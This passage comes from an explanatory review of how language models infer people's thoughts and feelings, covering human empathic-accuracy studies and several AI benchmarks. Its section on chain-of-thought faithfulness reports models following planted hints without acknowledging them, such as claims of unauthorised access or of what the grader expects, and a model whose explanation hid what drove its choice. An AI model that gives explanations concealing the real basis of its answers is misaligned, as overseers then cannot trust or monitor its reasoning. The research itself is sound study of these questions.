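| Unsupported beliefs | 645 | 1,510 | 446 | 233 |
| Total | 1,238 | 3,396 | 1,265 | 1,577 |

(The published total for o3-mini in the first dialogue is 204, but its parts add up to 177. This table adds up the parts.)

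People added far fewer unsupported beliefs than any model, but their total was higher than those of o3-mini and Gemma. That would be surprising if the counts were reliable.

#### How far to trust the counts

Each model judged its own account, and Claude also judged the people's. Claude's total could therefore be high because it annotated poorly, wrote more, or judged strictly. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the judges' decisions by hand for the first dialogue.

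| Account | Judge | Errors reported | Errors confirmed by hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | o3-mini | 177 | 155 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 186 | 147 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 528 | 383 |
| People without video | Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 98 |

Nearly half of what Claude flagged as errors in the people's account were not errors. The people had slightly more reported errors than o3-mini and Gemma, but clearly the fewest confirmed errors. This check covers only one dialogue, and it can't reveal errors that a judge missed, so a lenient judge that reports only the most obvious errors would look very accurate. Using the same judge for every account would have made the comparison fairer.

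#### Errors and missing information

Some differences from the video account come from information missing from the transcript rather than from errors of inference. If the searcher silently walks into the next room, nobody could learn this from the transcript. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz distinguish these two kinds of difference but count them together.

Comparing the models with the people who had no video is a rough way to separate missing information from poor inference, because those people knew no more about the building than the models did. By the judges' counts, they contradicted the video account about as often as Claude and somewhat more often than Gemma. Many of the contradictions may therefore come from information missing from the transcript. Unsupported beliefs are better evidence of poor inference, since an annotator who can't tell what has changed can write "no change".

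Some of the unsupported beliefs are debatable, though. When the director asked whether there was a cubicle on the right and a door straight ahead, o3-mini wrote that the director's goal was to confirm features of the environment in order to navigate accurately. This seems a fair reading, but it counts as an error because the video account included no new goal. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz suggest that the director's "uh" triggered the mistake. To show this, they would need to remove the "uh" and see whether o3-mini still added the goal.

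They conclude that the models rely on patterns in language more than on an understanding of the situation. The results fit this conclusion but don't establish it, given the problems with the judges and the small sample. The models are also from 2025 or earlier and received no pictures.

The video account is also partly guesswork. The camera shows where the searcher was, and two people then agreed on what the searcher must have believed, but nobody asked the searcher. This method is reasonable for judging where the searcher thought a box was, but it would give much weaker evidence of whether the searcher was getting annoyed with the director.

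### How well people read each other

Researchers have little choice but to rely on a person's own account of their passing thoughts and feelings. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* (2024), a review of research on reading minds accurately, contrasts these with personality traits, which it says researchers can also check against reports from people who know the person.

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed the standard method in the 1990s.

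1. Researchers film someone in a conversation or an interview.
2. That person watches the film, pauses it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes it down.
3. Someone else watches the film up to each of those moments and writes down what they think the person was thinking or feeling.
4. Judges compare each guess with the person's own report. They give 2 points for essentially the same content, 1 for similar content and 0 for different content.
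5. The score is the percentage of possible points.

Suppose Hanna reports thinking "Nobody even read my plan" and later wondering when her train left. The guess "She feels left out" might earn 1 point for the first thought, and "She is still angry" would earn 0 for the second. The total is 1 point out of a possible 4, or 25%.

Ickes called the ability to infer another person's thoughts and feelings "empathic accuracy". *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* (2025) uses "inferential accuracy" instead, because people can also use the skill against others, as a poker player does to win an opponent's money. People are not very good at it, even with those they know well. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men earned an average of 20% of the possible points for inferring their partners' thoughts.

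Words seem to be the most useful clue to what a person thought or felt. Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, describe earlier experiments in which people who only heard a recording did about as well as people who also saw it. People who only read a transcript did worse than those who heard the recording, but better than those who saw only silent video. This is encouraging for language models that read text, though they lose whatever the voice adds. How much the words help also depends on whether the speaker says what they are thinking.

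In Hodges and Kezer's study, 326 White American students guessed the thoughts of nine men who had grown up in the Middle East. Guesses that matched the men's spoken words more closely were more accurate. Unexpectedly, guesses that relied more on stereotypes were also more accurate. An earlier study of new mothers had found the same link between stereotypes and accuracy, because many of the mothers had the thoughts that people expect new mothers to have.

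A model could likewise score well on Hanna's thoughts just by knowing what slighted colleagues usually think.

### Taking a perspective and getting one

Many of the prompts described earlier tell a model to take another person's perspective. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, tested whether the same advice helps people. Of 336 people they surveyed, about two thirds expected it to help. The researchers then ran 25 experiments in which some participants were told to imagine being the other person and others were not. Participants judged emotions from faces and postures, tried to spot fake smiles and lies, or predicted the preferences of strangers and partners.

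Overall, the instruction made people slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = −0.23). They reported trying harder to take the other person's perspective, so the drop was not because they ignored the instruction.

The last experiment also tested asking the partner directly, using 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted how the other would rate 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale. Beforehand, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person. Others spent that time asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

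| What the predictor did | Average error, in points | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined being their partner | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15, 1.21 | 7.4, 6.4 | 14.5, 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking helped, as expected, but people who had asked were, surprisingly, hardly more confident than people who had not. Everyone greatly overestimated how many answers they had got right, especially those who had imagined being their partner. *Through a looking glass darkly* (2019) likewise suggests that people mostly cannot tell when they are using an effective method.

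People who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. The survey's designers had chosen unrelated statements, so knowing a partner's view on one did not help with the rest.

#### What this suggests about models

The instruction did help with one kind of task. In a false-belief story about a girl called Vicki and her violin, participants who imagined being Vicki were less likely to expect her to look where only they knew the violin was. Eyal and colleagues point out that reducing a known error must improve scores on a test built around that error. Someone who tends to guess "tails" will predict a two-headed coin better after losing that habit, without having learned anything about the coin. Couples often share opinions, so a partner who stops assuming agreement can become less accurate.

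SimToM and similar methods make large gains on false-belief stories, but the gains may come from correcting one predictable error.

But the experiments don't show that such prompts are useless for models. People probably consider others' perspectives to some extent without being told to, whereas a model that has to answer at once may not make an inference it is capable of. Many of the experiments also used faces and postures, which text messages lack. A direct test would give a model real people's messages, with and without a perspective prompt, and compare its readings with what the writers said they had felt.

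### Models compared with people's own reports

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) provides the kind of data such a test would need. Eleven American adults had 200 conversations with chatbots about assigned topics such as money or friends. The participants marked shifts in their mood using 20 emotion words, said how they would have liked the chatbot to behave, and compared alternative replies. Eleven other models then predicted these answers turn by turn from the conversations.

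The models were poor at identifying the emotions people reported. On a scale where 1 means finding every reported emotion and adding no others, all of them scored between 0.11 and 0.14. With partial credit for similar emotions, they scored between 0.23 and 0.28. The way the answers were scored may explain some of these low results. "Nervous" and "jittery" are different labels, and marking a shift was optional during the conversation, so a model could lose points for identifying a feeling that the person had but did not record.

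With partial credit, the models averaged 0.31 for participants who reported no mental health diagnosis and 0.20 for those who reported one. All eleven models showed this gap. But only five participants reported a diagnosis, so a few individuals could account for much of the gap.

Models that predicted one kind of answer well often did badly on another. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at choosing which of two replies the person preferred (65% correct, compared with 50% for guessing) but the worst at predicting which behaviours the person wanted from the chatbot. Five of the models tended to rank higher the replies that the person ranked lower.

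Lubrano and colleagues also tried giving the models each person's earlier mood and psychological profile, and separately asked the models to write out their reasoning. Neither change improved the overall score for most models. This fits the experiment with couples, where information about one opinion did not help with others. Knowing that Hanna is generally anxious would not be enough to show what she meant by "Fine".

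Another study seems much more favourable to models. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that inferred things about people, such as their goals, relationships and habits, from their ChatGPT histories. Eighteen users rated 215 of these inferences and judged 77% accurate.

The two results differ less than they seem to. In AttuneBench, people reported their feelings without seeing the model's guess, and the guess had to match their report. In the ChatGPT study, people saw the inference first and then decided whether it was right. An inference like "may feel work pressure while sick" is much easier to agree with than to come up with independently, and it would fit a great many people. Users also chose half of the inferences themselves, picking ones that stood out to them. Most of the categories concerned lasting traits and interests, which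 should be easier to infer from a long history than a momentary feeling is from one message.

### Letting the speaker correct the reading

A chatbot talking to Hanna could check its guess by asking, "It sounds as if you're unhappy that nobody discussed your plan. Is that right?" She can then correct the guess before the chatbot writes a reply that depends on it.

Users could easily have fixed many of the mistakes in the ChatGPT study. The tool treated a detail from a job description that one person had pasted in as a fact about that person. It took another person's single request as a habit, and that user wanted to be able to reply, "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time." The tool linked each inference to the messages behind it, which makes such corrections easier. Hanna may not want to argue about whether she is resentful, but she can easily point out that the team did discuss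 her plan.

Stating a reading to the user also has drawbacks. Monteiro and colleagues found that 14 of the 18 users were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and some of those inferences were accurate. Hanna may be annoyed and still not want a chatbot to tell her so. A suggested reading can also influence the user's answer, because agreeing is easier than explaining what is really wrong. To measure accuracy, the system should record its guess, ask an open question, and only then compare the guess with the answer. Developers should not count silence as agreement, since a user may ignore a wrong reading or not notice it.

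Asking people too many questions would be tiresome. In one experiment in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), models asked questions to uncover a person's true goals in planning tasks, such as whether a robot should move all the packages or just some. One model averaged six questions per task, another four and a third two. Models also answered the questions, using a description of the person's goals, so the experiment can't show whether real people would have the patience to answer or know the answers. A sensible rule would be to ask only when the possible readings call for different replies. Joel could ask to use Hanna's timeline and promise details later without asking how she feels, because that reply would suit her whether she is resentful or in a hurry.

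Joel's position is harder than the chatbot's, because the model is talking to him about someone else. He can correct the model's facts, but if he confirms that Hanna is resentful, he is only another outsider labeling her feelings. He would have to ask her. If he asks whether she is all right with his plan, she may just say "Fine" again. He might learn more by asking which parts of her own plan she would keep, because she can answer that without admitting she is annoyed.

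## Whether the written reasoning drives the answer

Even if Hanna confirms that the model described her intent and emotion correctly, its explanation may have had no effect on the draft, just as a student can copy a neighbour's answer and then write correct working above it.

A chain of thought is correct if each step fits the story. It causes the answer if a different chain would have led to a different answer. It is predictive if reading it helps someone foresee what the model will do in similar cases. A chain can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a chain that contains a mistake may still cause the answer. An explanation that the model writes after its answer did not cause that answer, but it may still help to predict the model's behaviour.

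### Interfering with the reasoning

The most direct test of whether a chain causes the answer is to change the chain. Researchers can cut it short and make the model answer. If the answer is the same after two sentences as after twenty, the other eighteen probably had little effect on it. Researchers can also insert an error. In the story about the demo phone, they might add "Hanna watched Joel move it" and let the model continue. A model that relies on its chain should now answer "the cupboard", while one whose answer was already fixed may still say "the drawer". But a model might also correct the error, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the chain has no effect.

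Tamera Lanham and colleagues tried both interventions on Anthropic's Claude models in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the chain's influence on the answer varied substantially from task to task. A result about mathematics may therefore not hold for questions about feelings.

Some later findings are more extreme. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* covers a 2025 study by Weiyan Shi and colleagues, in which 30% to 60% of the steps that open reasoning models wrote had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. William Merrill and his co-authors found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain. This may be because extra tokens of any kind give a model more computation before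 it answers. The researchers interviewed for the essay agreed that negative results from smaller open models may not apply to the newest models.

#### Planting a hint

Another approach is to change the question rather than the written reasoning. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an expert's supposed opinion. Models often followed the cue and gave reasons that never mentioned it. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

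Young extended this test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that all pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's written reasoning contained an acknowledgment of relying on the hint.

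| Hint | Answers that changed | Chains that acknowledged the hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Hidden data attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

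The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The sixth hint only reordered the options and changed just 186 answers, which gives a rough idea of how often a model switches for reasons unrelated to a hint. If 186 of the 650 changes in the first row had nothing to do with the hint, and none of those chains mentioned it, the rate for the rest would be about 50%, still the lowest in the table.

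The hints that apply social pressure are the most relevant to Joel. He might add to his prompt, "I'm sure she's happy with it." The model could then repeat his conclusion and justify it entirely from Hanna's words, without mentioning that he had supplied it.

The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young also used a classifier that first searched for key phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. With this method, the overall rate was 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The two methods differ in how they classify chains that mention the professor without making clear that the professor's view decided the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, well above the earlier 39%, perhaps partly because Young worded the hints more explicitly.

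A rough keyword search also found the hint in about 87.5% of chains but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If Joel sees only the draft and a justification, he may miss the part of the output that mentions his remark.

A planted hint is informative only when the model follows it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests lose their value as models improve. In a summary of their work, they write that Claude Opus 4 had already begun to reliably ignore the usual hints, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The open models Young tested still often followed the hints.

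#### Where the link breaks

A model might write that Hanna is resentful, conclude that Joel should apologise, and then draft an apology. The conclusion might not follow from the model's reading of Hanna, or the draft might not follow from the conclusion. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separates these two failures in poker, where a program can check each step.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 stated its decision on a labelled line, its action contradicted that line only 0.7% of the time. When Wang used a program to pick the decision out of ordinary prose, the apparent rate of contradiction rose to 26.4%. Most of these apparent contradictions were measurement errors, because the prose mentioned options that the model went on to reject.

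Haiku was weaker at turning its reasoning into a decision. In one hand, it estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the cost of staying in at 16.7% of the pot. It restated its rule, which was to raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than five points, but then decided not to raise because the hand was "marginal". Wang found 218 such lapses in about 1,900 decisions, and 99.5% of them erred toward caution. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut these lapses from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

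A habit of apologising could similarly override the model's written reasoning that "she is just in a hurry". Even if an action perfectly matched the stated decision, that would not prove that one caused the other, since earlier computation in the model may have produced both.

### A belief for every sentence

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, studied the link between reasoning and answers in false-belief stories. They wrote seven basic stories by hand, altered each in up to ten ways, and used templates to turn every story into 16 versions, producing 1,088 questions. Many of these are controls, such as a question about what a container really holds. They also annotated what the character believes after each sentence.

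| What happens | What Esther thinks is in the bag |
| --- | --- |
| She finds a paper bag that she cannot see into | Unknown |
| The bag holds sweets and no vegetables | Unknown |
| Its label is "vegetables" | Unknown |
| She does not open it | Unknown |
| She reads the label | Vegetables |

Six open models answered each question both directly and after writing down the character's belief sentence by sentence. The models were Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Vicuna 33B, Yi 34B, Mixtral 8x7B and DBRX. The table gives average accuracy across the six models on the false-belief questions. The first five alterations below the original are new, and the last five are Ullman's.

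| Change to the story | Answer directly | Write beliefs first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| Irrelevant details surround the container | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| A known trickster supplies the information | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| The character can rely on a past pattern | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| The object changes by itself, as when green mangos turn red | 55.7% | 43.6% |
| The giver's knowledge of the character's tastes suggests the contents | 37.6% | 25.5% |
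| The question is about another character's belief | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| The character filled or labelled the container | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| The container is transparent | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| The character cannot read the label | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| The object is on the container instead of in it | 32.9% | 24.2% |

Writing out the beliefs helped a lot with the original stories but lowered accuracy on four of the ten alterations. Across all the false-belief questions, it raised accuracy only from 49.9% to 53.8%. Nickel and colleagues suggest that an early detail, such as the fact that Charlie cannot read, loses influence as the model writes more steps. Several averages are well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so these models seem to have preferred the answer from the familiar version.

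The individual results are uncertain because each kind of alteration has few false-belief questions. Judging by the percentages, each model answered at most about 14 per alteration, and only eight for characters who cannot read. Mixtral's score on the stories about tastes fell from 14.3% to zero when it wrote out beliefs, a difference of two questions.

No model scored above 50% on all ten alterations. Nickel and colleagues credit Llama 3 70B and DBRX with limited robustness, which they define as scoring above 50% on at least five. Their figures show that Llama 2 70B also met this threshold when it answered directly. The threshold is low, since random guessing would meet it fairly often.

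#### Matching a chain to the annotations

A model's chain counts as correct if it lists the annotated beliefs in order and ends with the right one. It may skip a repeated belief but not a change of belief. For Esther, "unknown, vegetables" is correct, but "sweets, vegetables" is wrong even though it leads to the right answer, because she never thought the bag held sweets. Where a sentence can be read in more than one way, the annotations allow more than one chain.

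Nickel and colleagues then measured how closely correct chains went with correct answers, using the phi coefficient:

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

Here *a* is the number of cases in which both the chain and the answer are right, *b* the number in which only the chain is right, *c* the number in which only the answer is right, and *d* the number in which both are wrong. A φ of 0 means no association, and 1 means that right chains and right answers always occur together. If, out of 100 questions, *a* is 45, *b* is 5, *c* is 20 and *d* is 30, then φ is 1,250 / 2,385, or about 0.52.

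The researchers call a model faithful if φ is at least 0.4 and statistically significant. Four of the six models qualified.

| Model | φ |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.55 |
| DBRX | 0.49 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.43 |
| Vicuna 33B | 0.34 |
| Yi 34B | 0.31 |

They also checked for what they call a placebo effect, in which writing out beliefs raises accuracy even when the beliefs are wrong. In that case, the benefit must come from something else, such as the format or the extra text. They found this effect only in Mixtral. From both results, they conclude that the models largely follow the reasoning they write, and that wrong answers mostly come from flawed steps in that reasoning.

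#### Why the correlation does not establish a cause

Some stories are harder than others, and this alone could produce the correlation, even if a model's chains had no effect on its answers. On the easy half of the questions, such a model might have a 90% chance of writing a correct chain and an independent 90% chance of answering correctly. On the hard half, both chances might be 20%, also independent. Over all the questions, φ would be about 0.49, well above the threshold for calling the model faithful.

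The placebo check has a similar weakness, because nobody assigned right and wrong chains to the models at random. A model that misreads a story tends to write a wrong chain and give a wrong answer, even if the chain has no effect on the answer.

The matching rule builds in some agreement between the chain and the answer, because a correct chain has to end with the right belief, which is usually the answer to the question. The rule can also make a model look less faithful than it is. If a model writes "sweets, vegetables" and answers "vegetables", its answer may follow directly from its last line, but the case lowers φ because the chain is wrong and the answer is right.

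The annotations would make a causal test fairly easy. A researcher could take a finished chain for Esther's story, change the last belief from "vegetables" to "sweets", and have the model answer from the edited chain. If the answer changed to "sweets" much more often than it did after a rewording that kept the belief the same, the chain would be driving the answer.

The models also date from 2023 and 2024. Nickel and colleagues tested no closed models, and they left out reasoning models because they could not control how those models structured their reasoning chains. In a small test by de Haan and colleagues, newer reasoning models answered most of Ullman's altered tasks correctly. These accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but the problem of inferring cause from correlation applies to any model.

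### Asking a model which reasoning is more faithful

Shinoda and colleagues argue that Shoes-of-Others prefilling beats a step-by-step opening because its outputs are more faithful. They took questions that a model had answered correctly with both openings and had GPT-4o mini judge which output was more faithful. Restricting the comparison to correct answers was sensible, because a judge might otherwise favour whichever output got the question right.

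| Model | Test | Shoes-of-Others more faithful | Tie | Step-by-step more faithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | ToMATO | 17.5% | 66.4% | 16.0% |
| Mistral 7B | ToMBench | 25.6% | 53.9% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | ToMATO | 18.2% | 67.5% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | ToMBench | 19.2% | 66.8% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | ToMATO | 11.3% | 79.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | ToMBench | 9.5% | 78.0% | 12.5% |

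The differences are small, and the last row shows the opposite result even though Shoes-of-Others was more accurate there too. Across question types, larger wins in these comparisons tended to go with larger gains in accuracy. Shinoda and colleagues take this as a sign that more faithful thoughts improve the answers.

But the judge's instructions were to consider the "truthfulness" of the responses, solve the question itself, and compare both outputs with its own answer. This measures whether the reasoning is right about the character. Truer reasoning can be expected to go with better answers whether or not it produced them. A judge can't tell which is the case by reading, because reasoning that drives the answer can look the same as reasoning that doesn't. GPT-4o mini was also a weak choice of judge, since it answered only 60% of the first-order ToMBench questions correctly. Shinoda and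 colleagues acknowledge that judge bias may affect the results and that something other than faithfulness may explain part of the improvement.

### Higher scores with less reasoning

If a theory-of-mind test required written reasoning, training a model to pass it should preserve or improve that reasoning. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five small Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 questions about who believes what. In reinforcement learning, a model earned 1 point for putting its thoughts and answer in the required format and 2 points for a correct answer, and lost the same amounts for failing. The quality of the thoughts did not affect the score. The researchers also fine-tuned copies of the models on the correct answers alone, without reasoning. The table gives accuracy on HiToM, the test with nested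 beliefs about objects in containers.

| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.3% | 70.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.7% | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.2% | 81.2% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.2% | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, long-context version | 40.7% | 84.5% | 86.5% |

With reinforcement learning, the 1.5B model nearly doubled its score while its responses became 88.4% shorter. The two smallest models often just repeated the answer or imitated the prompt's layout instead of reasoning. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". The 7B models' responses stayed about the same length, and the long-context version often tracked what each character had seen and what knowledge the characters shared.

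Fine-tuning on answers alone did at least as well on HiToM for every model. The fine-tuned models also handled fourth-order questions, though they were trained only on questions up to the third order. However, their scores on a mathematics test fell almost to zero.

These results show that a model can score well on such tests without writing out anyone's beliefs. The model might still track those beliefs internally. A simpler possibility is that it learned regularities in the stories, since scripts generate the HiToM stories from templates. On ToMi, the fixed rules that Qian and colleagues wrote for UserHarness answered every question correctly without a language model.

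The longer chains of the 7B models may still have influenced their answers. To test whether those chains contained useful information, Lu and colleagues gave them to GPT-4o mini. Its accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8% with chains from the long-context model, and was still 77.3% after the researchers removed each chain's closing sentence, which often gave the answer. With chains from the 3B model, accuracy was 76.2% with the closing sentence and 55.8% without it. The long-context model's chains therefore contain much of what another model needs to answer, but the model that wrote them may not have used them in the same way.

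Ratings of the reasoning were a poor guide to the accuracy of the answers. On fourth-order questions, GPT-4.1 rated DeepSeek-V3's reasoning at 0.83 out of 1 and the trained long-context model's at 0.72, but DeepSeek-V3 got only 58.7% of the answers right, while the trained model got 94.5%.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

An explanation may contain some truth about how a model decides even if it does not cause the answer. Mayne and colleagues test this by checking whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease. If it explains its answer by the patient's age, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger but otherwise identical patient.

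The observers are five other language models. Each sees the original question, the model's answer and the new question, and makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

*NSG* = (*Acc*with − *Acc*without) / (1 − *Acc*without)

*NSG* stands for normalized simulatability gain, and *Acc* is the observers' accuracy with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so *NSG* is 0.3. A negative value means the explanation misled the observers.

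Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of questions from existing datasets on health, business and ethics. Most pairs differed in only one or two details. The explanations of all 18 models helped, including those of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *NSG* ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, and accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 points.

Any sensible explanation might help an observer a little, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. They infer that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that an outsider cannot get from the answer. They add that this knowledge may come from facts the model learned about itself in training, rather than from observing its own reasoning.

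This result is more hopeful than earlier ones. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites a 2023 study in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but the more convincing explanations did not help them predict the model any better. The 2024 paper also warns that people may predict from general knowledge and ignore the explanation. Mayne and colleagues largely address this problem by first measuring prediction accuracy without the explanation.

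Some explanations still mislead badly. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would not take active measures, without mentioning gender. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

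Mayne and colleagues set causation aside because they expect explanations to cause answers less often as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and they want a measure that will still work then. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), tests of models before release indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A predictive explanation would be useful to Joel. If the model writes that Hanna is resentful because nobody discussed her plan, he could expect a different reading once he adds that the team had discussed it at length. But none of the questions in Mayne and colleagues' study was about what a speaker meant, and all of them had two possible answers, whereas a free-form reply to a colleague can change in many more ways.

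### Changing the stated feeling

For a dialogue system that describes the other speaker before replying, the most informative experiment is to change a particular feeling or intention in the description and check whether the content of the reply changes to match. The shuffled control missing from ToMAgent's tests would compare scores instead.

Hanna's "Fine, do it your way" suits the purpose because it can be read in several ways. With a less ambiguous message, a model might sensibly ignore a false description, which would look like unfaithfulness. The researcher replaces the model's description with one of three sentences of similar length and has the model write the reply.

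| Description the researcher supplies | A reply that matches |
| --- | --- |
| Hanna resents the decision | Acknowledges her work and asks what she would keep |
| Hanna agrees with the decision | Thanks her and moves on to the next step |
| Hanna is in a hurry | Gives her one line now and promises details later |

People who cannot see the description then read each reply and guess which of the three the model received. If the description has no effect, they should be right about a third of the time. The researcher needs several replies for each description, because a model's wording varies from one attempt to the next, and also needs a paraphrase of the same description as a control. If "Hanna is annoyed about the decision" changes the reply as much as "Hanna is in a hurry" does, the reply depends more on the wording than on the feeling.

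Deleting the description shows whether the model would have given the same reply without it. Suppose the model apologises when its description is "resentful" and also when there is no description, but writes a single brisk line when the description is "in a hurry". The description can then change the reply, but the model would have apologised without it. If deleting the description also removes the apology, the apology depended on the description. If neither changing nor deleting the description alters the reply, the description plays no part in producing it.

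*DialToM* (2026) includes a related test in which a model reads a profile of a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust, then chooses the most plausible continuation of the conversation. A good score shows that a model can recognise dialogue that fits a given state of mind, but not that its own replies depend on the states it writes down.

Systems that pass the description from one component to another would be the easiest to test. *PsyProbe* (2026) presents a counselling system in which one module writes down the user's beliefs and desires, then labels what the user needs from the conversation as engaging, focusing, evoking or planning. A second module uses the label to choose a counselling technique. A researcher could change "engaging", which calls for empathic support, to "planning", which suits someone ready to agree on next steps, and leave everything else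 unchanged. The technique should change by design, but the model that writes the reply still receives the user's words and may keep responding to the distress in them with sympathy, whatever the label is.

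## Whether models use the mental states they name

Mary picks up a can of crisps in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The crisps inside have gone mouldy. She doesn't know this, so she will pay for them rather than report the mould, and paying is reasonable.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, gave 21 models 1,147 stories like this one, each with the same three questions. The first tests explicit theory of mind, because it asks about Mary's knowledge directly. The other two test applied theory of mind, because the model has to use her ignorance to predict or judge what she does. The gap between the two is a subtraction:

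gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

The stories are two sentences long and avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which might signal what to pay attention to. The model has to infer, for example, that shoppers can't see into a sealed can. Other stories involve hidden faults in second-hand goods, cheating that nobody witnessed, and the contents of locked phones.

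### Judging Mary by what the reader knows

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
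| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score of 10% is much worse than guessing. Llama-3.1-405B called the action unreasonable nine times out of ten, although it had nearly always said the person didn't know about the problem. It seems to have judged people like Mary by what the reader knows. Reasoning models generally did better, but GPT-5 (August 2025), the newest model in the study, still had a large gap.

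Writing out its reasoning did not always help a model account for the relevant facts. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox towards the community garden and doesn't know that a venomous snake is hidden inside. GPT-4o's written reasoning went from the danger of the snake to the conclusion that the neighbour's main concern would be safety, and it predicted that the neighbour would alert animal control. Someone unaware of the snake would more likely offer to help carry the box.

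Gu and colleagues tried other wordings and answer options for the third question on three large models, and none of the models scored above 30%. This suggests that the low scores weren't caused only by ambiguity in the original question, "Was that reasonable?", which could mean "Was it a good idea to buy mouldy crisps?" They also asked people the questions about 50 of the stories, and people's accuracy fell much less than the models' between the first question and the other two.

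In every story, though, the person is unaware of the problem, so the right answers are always "no", the action of someone who doesn't know, and "reasonable". A model that assumed nobody ever knows anything would get full marks on the first question. Gu and colleagues left out stories in which Mary knows about the mould because a model could then predict her behaviour from the facts alone. That is a good reason not to rely on such stories alone, but including some would have exposed a model that always gives the same answer. Extra reasoning made o3-mini treat more characters as mistaken, whether they were or not, and on this test that change would appear only as an improvement.

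### What a reminder recovers

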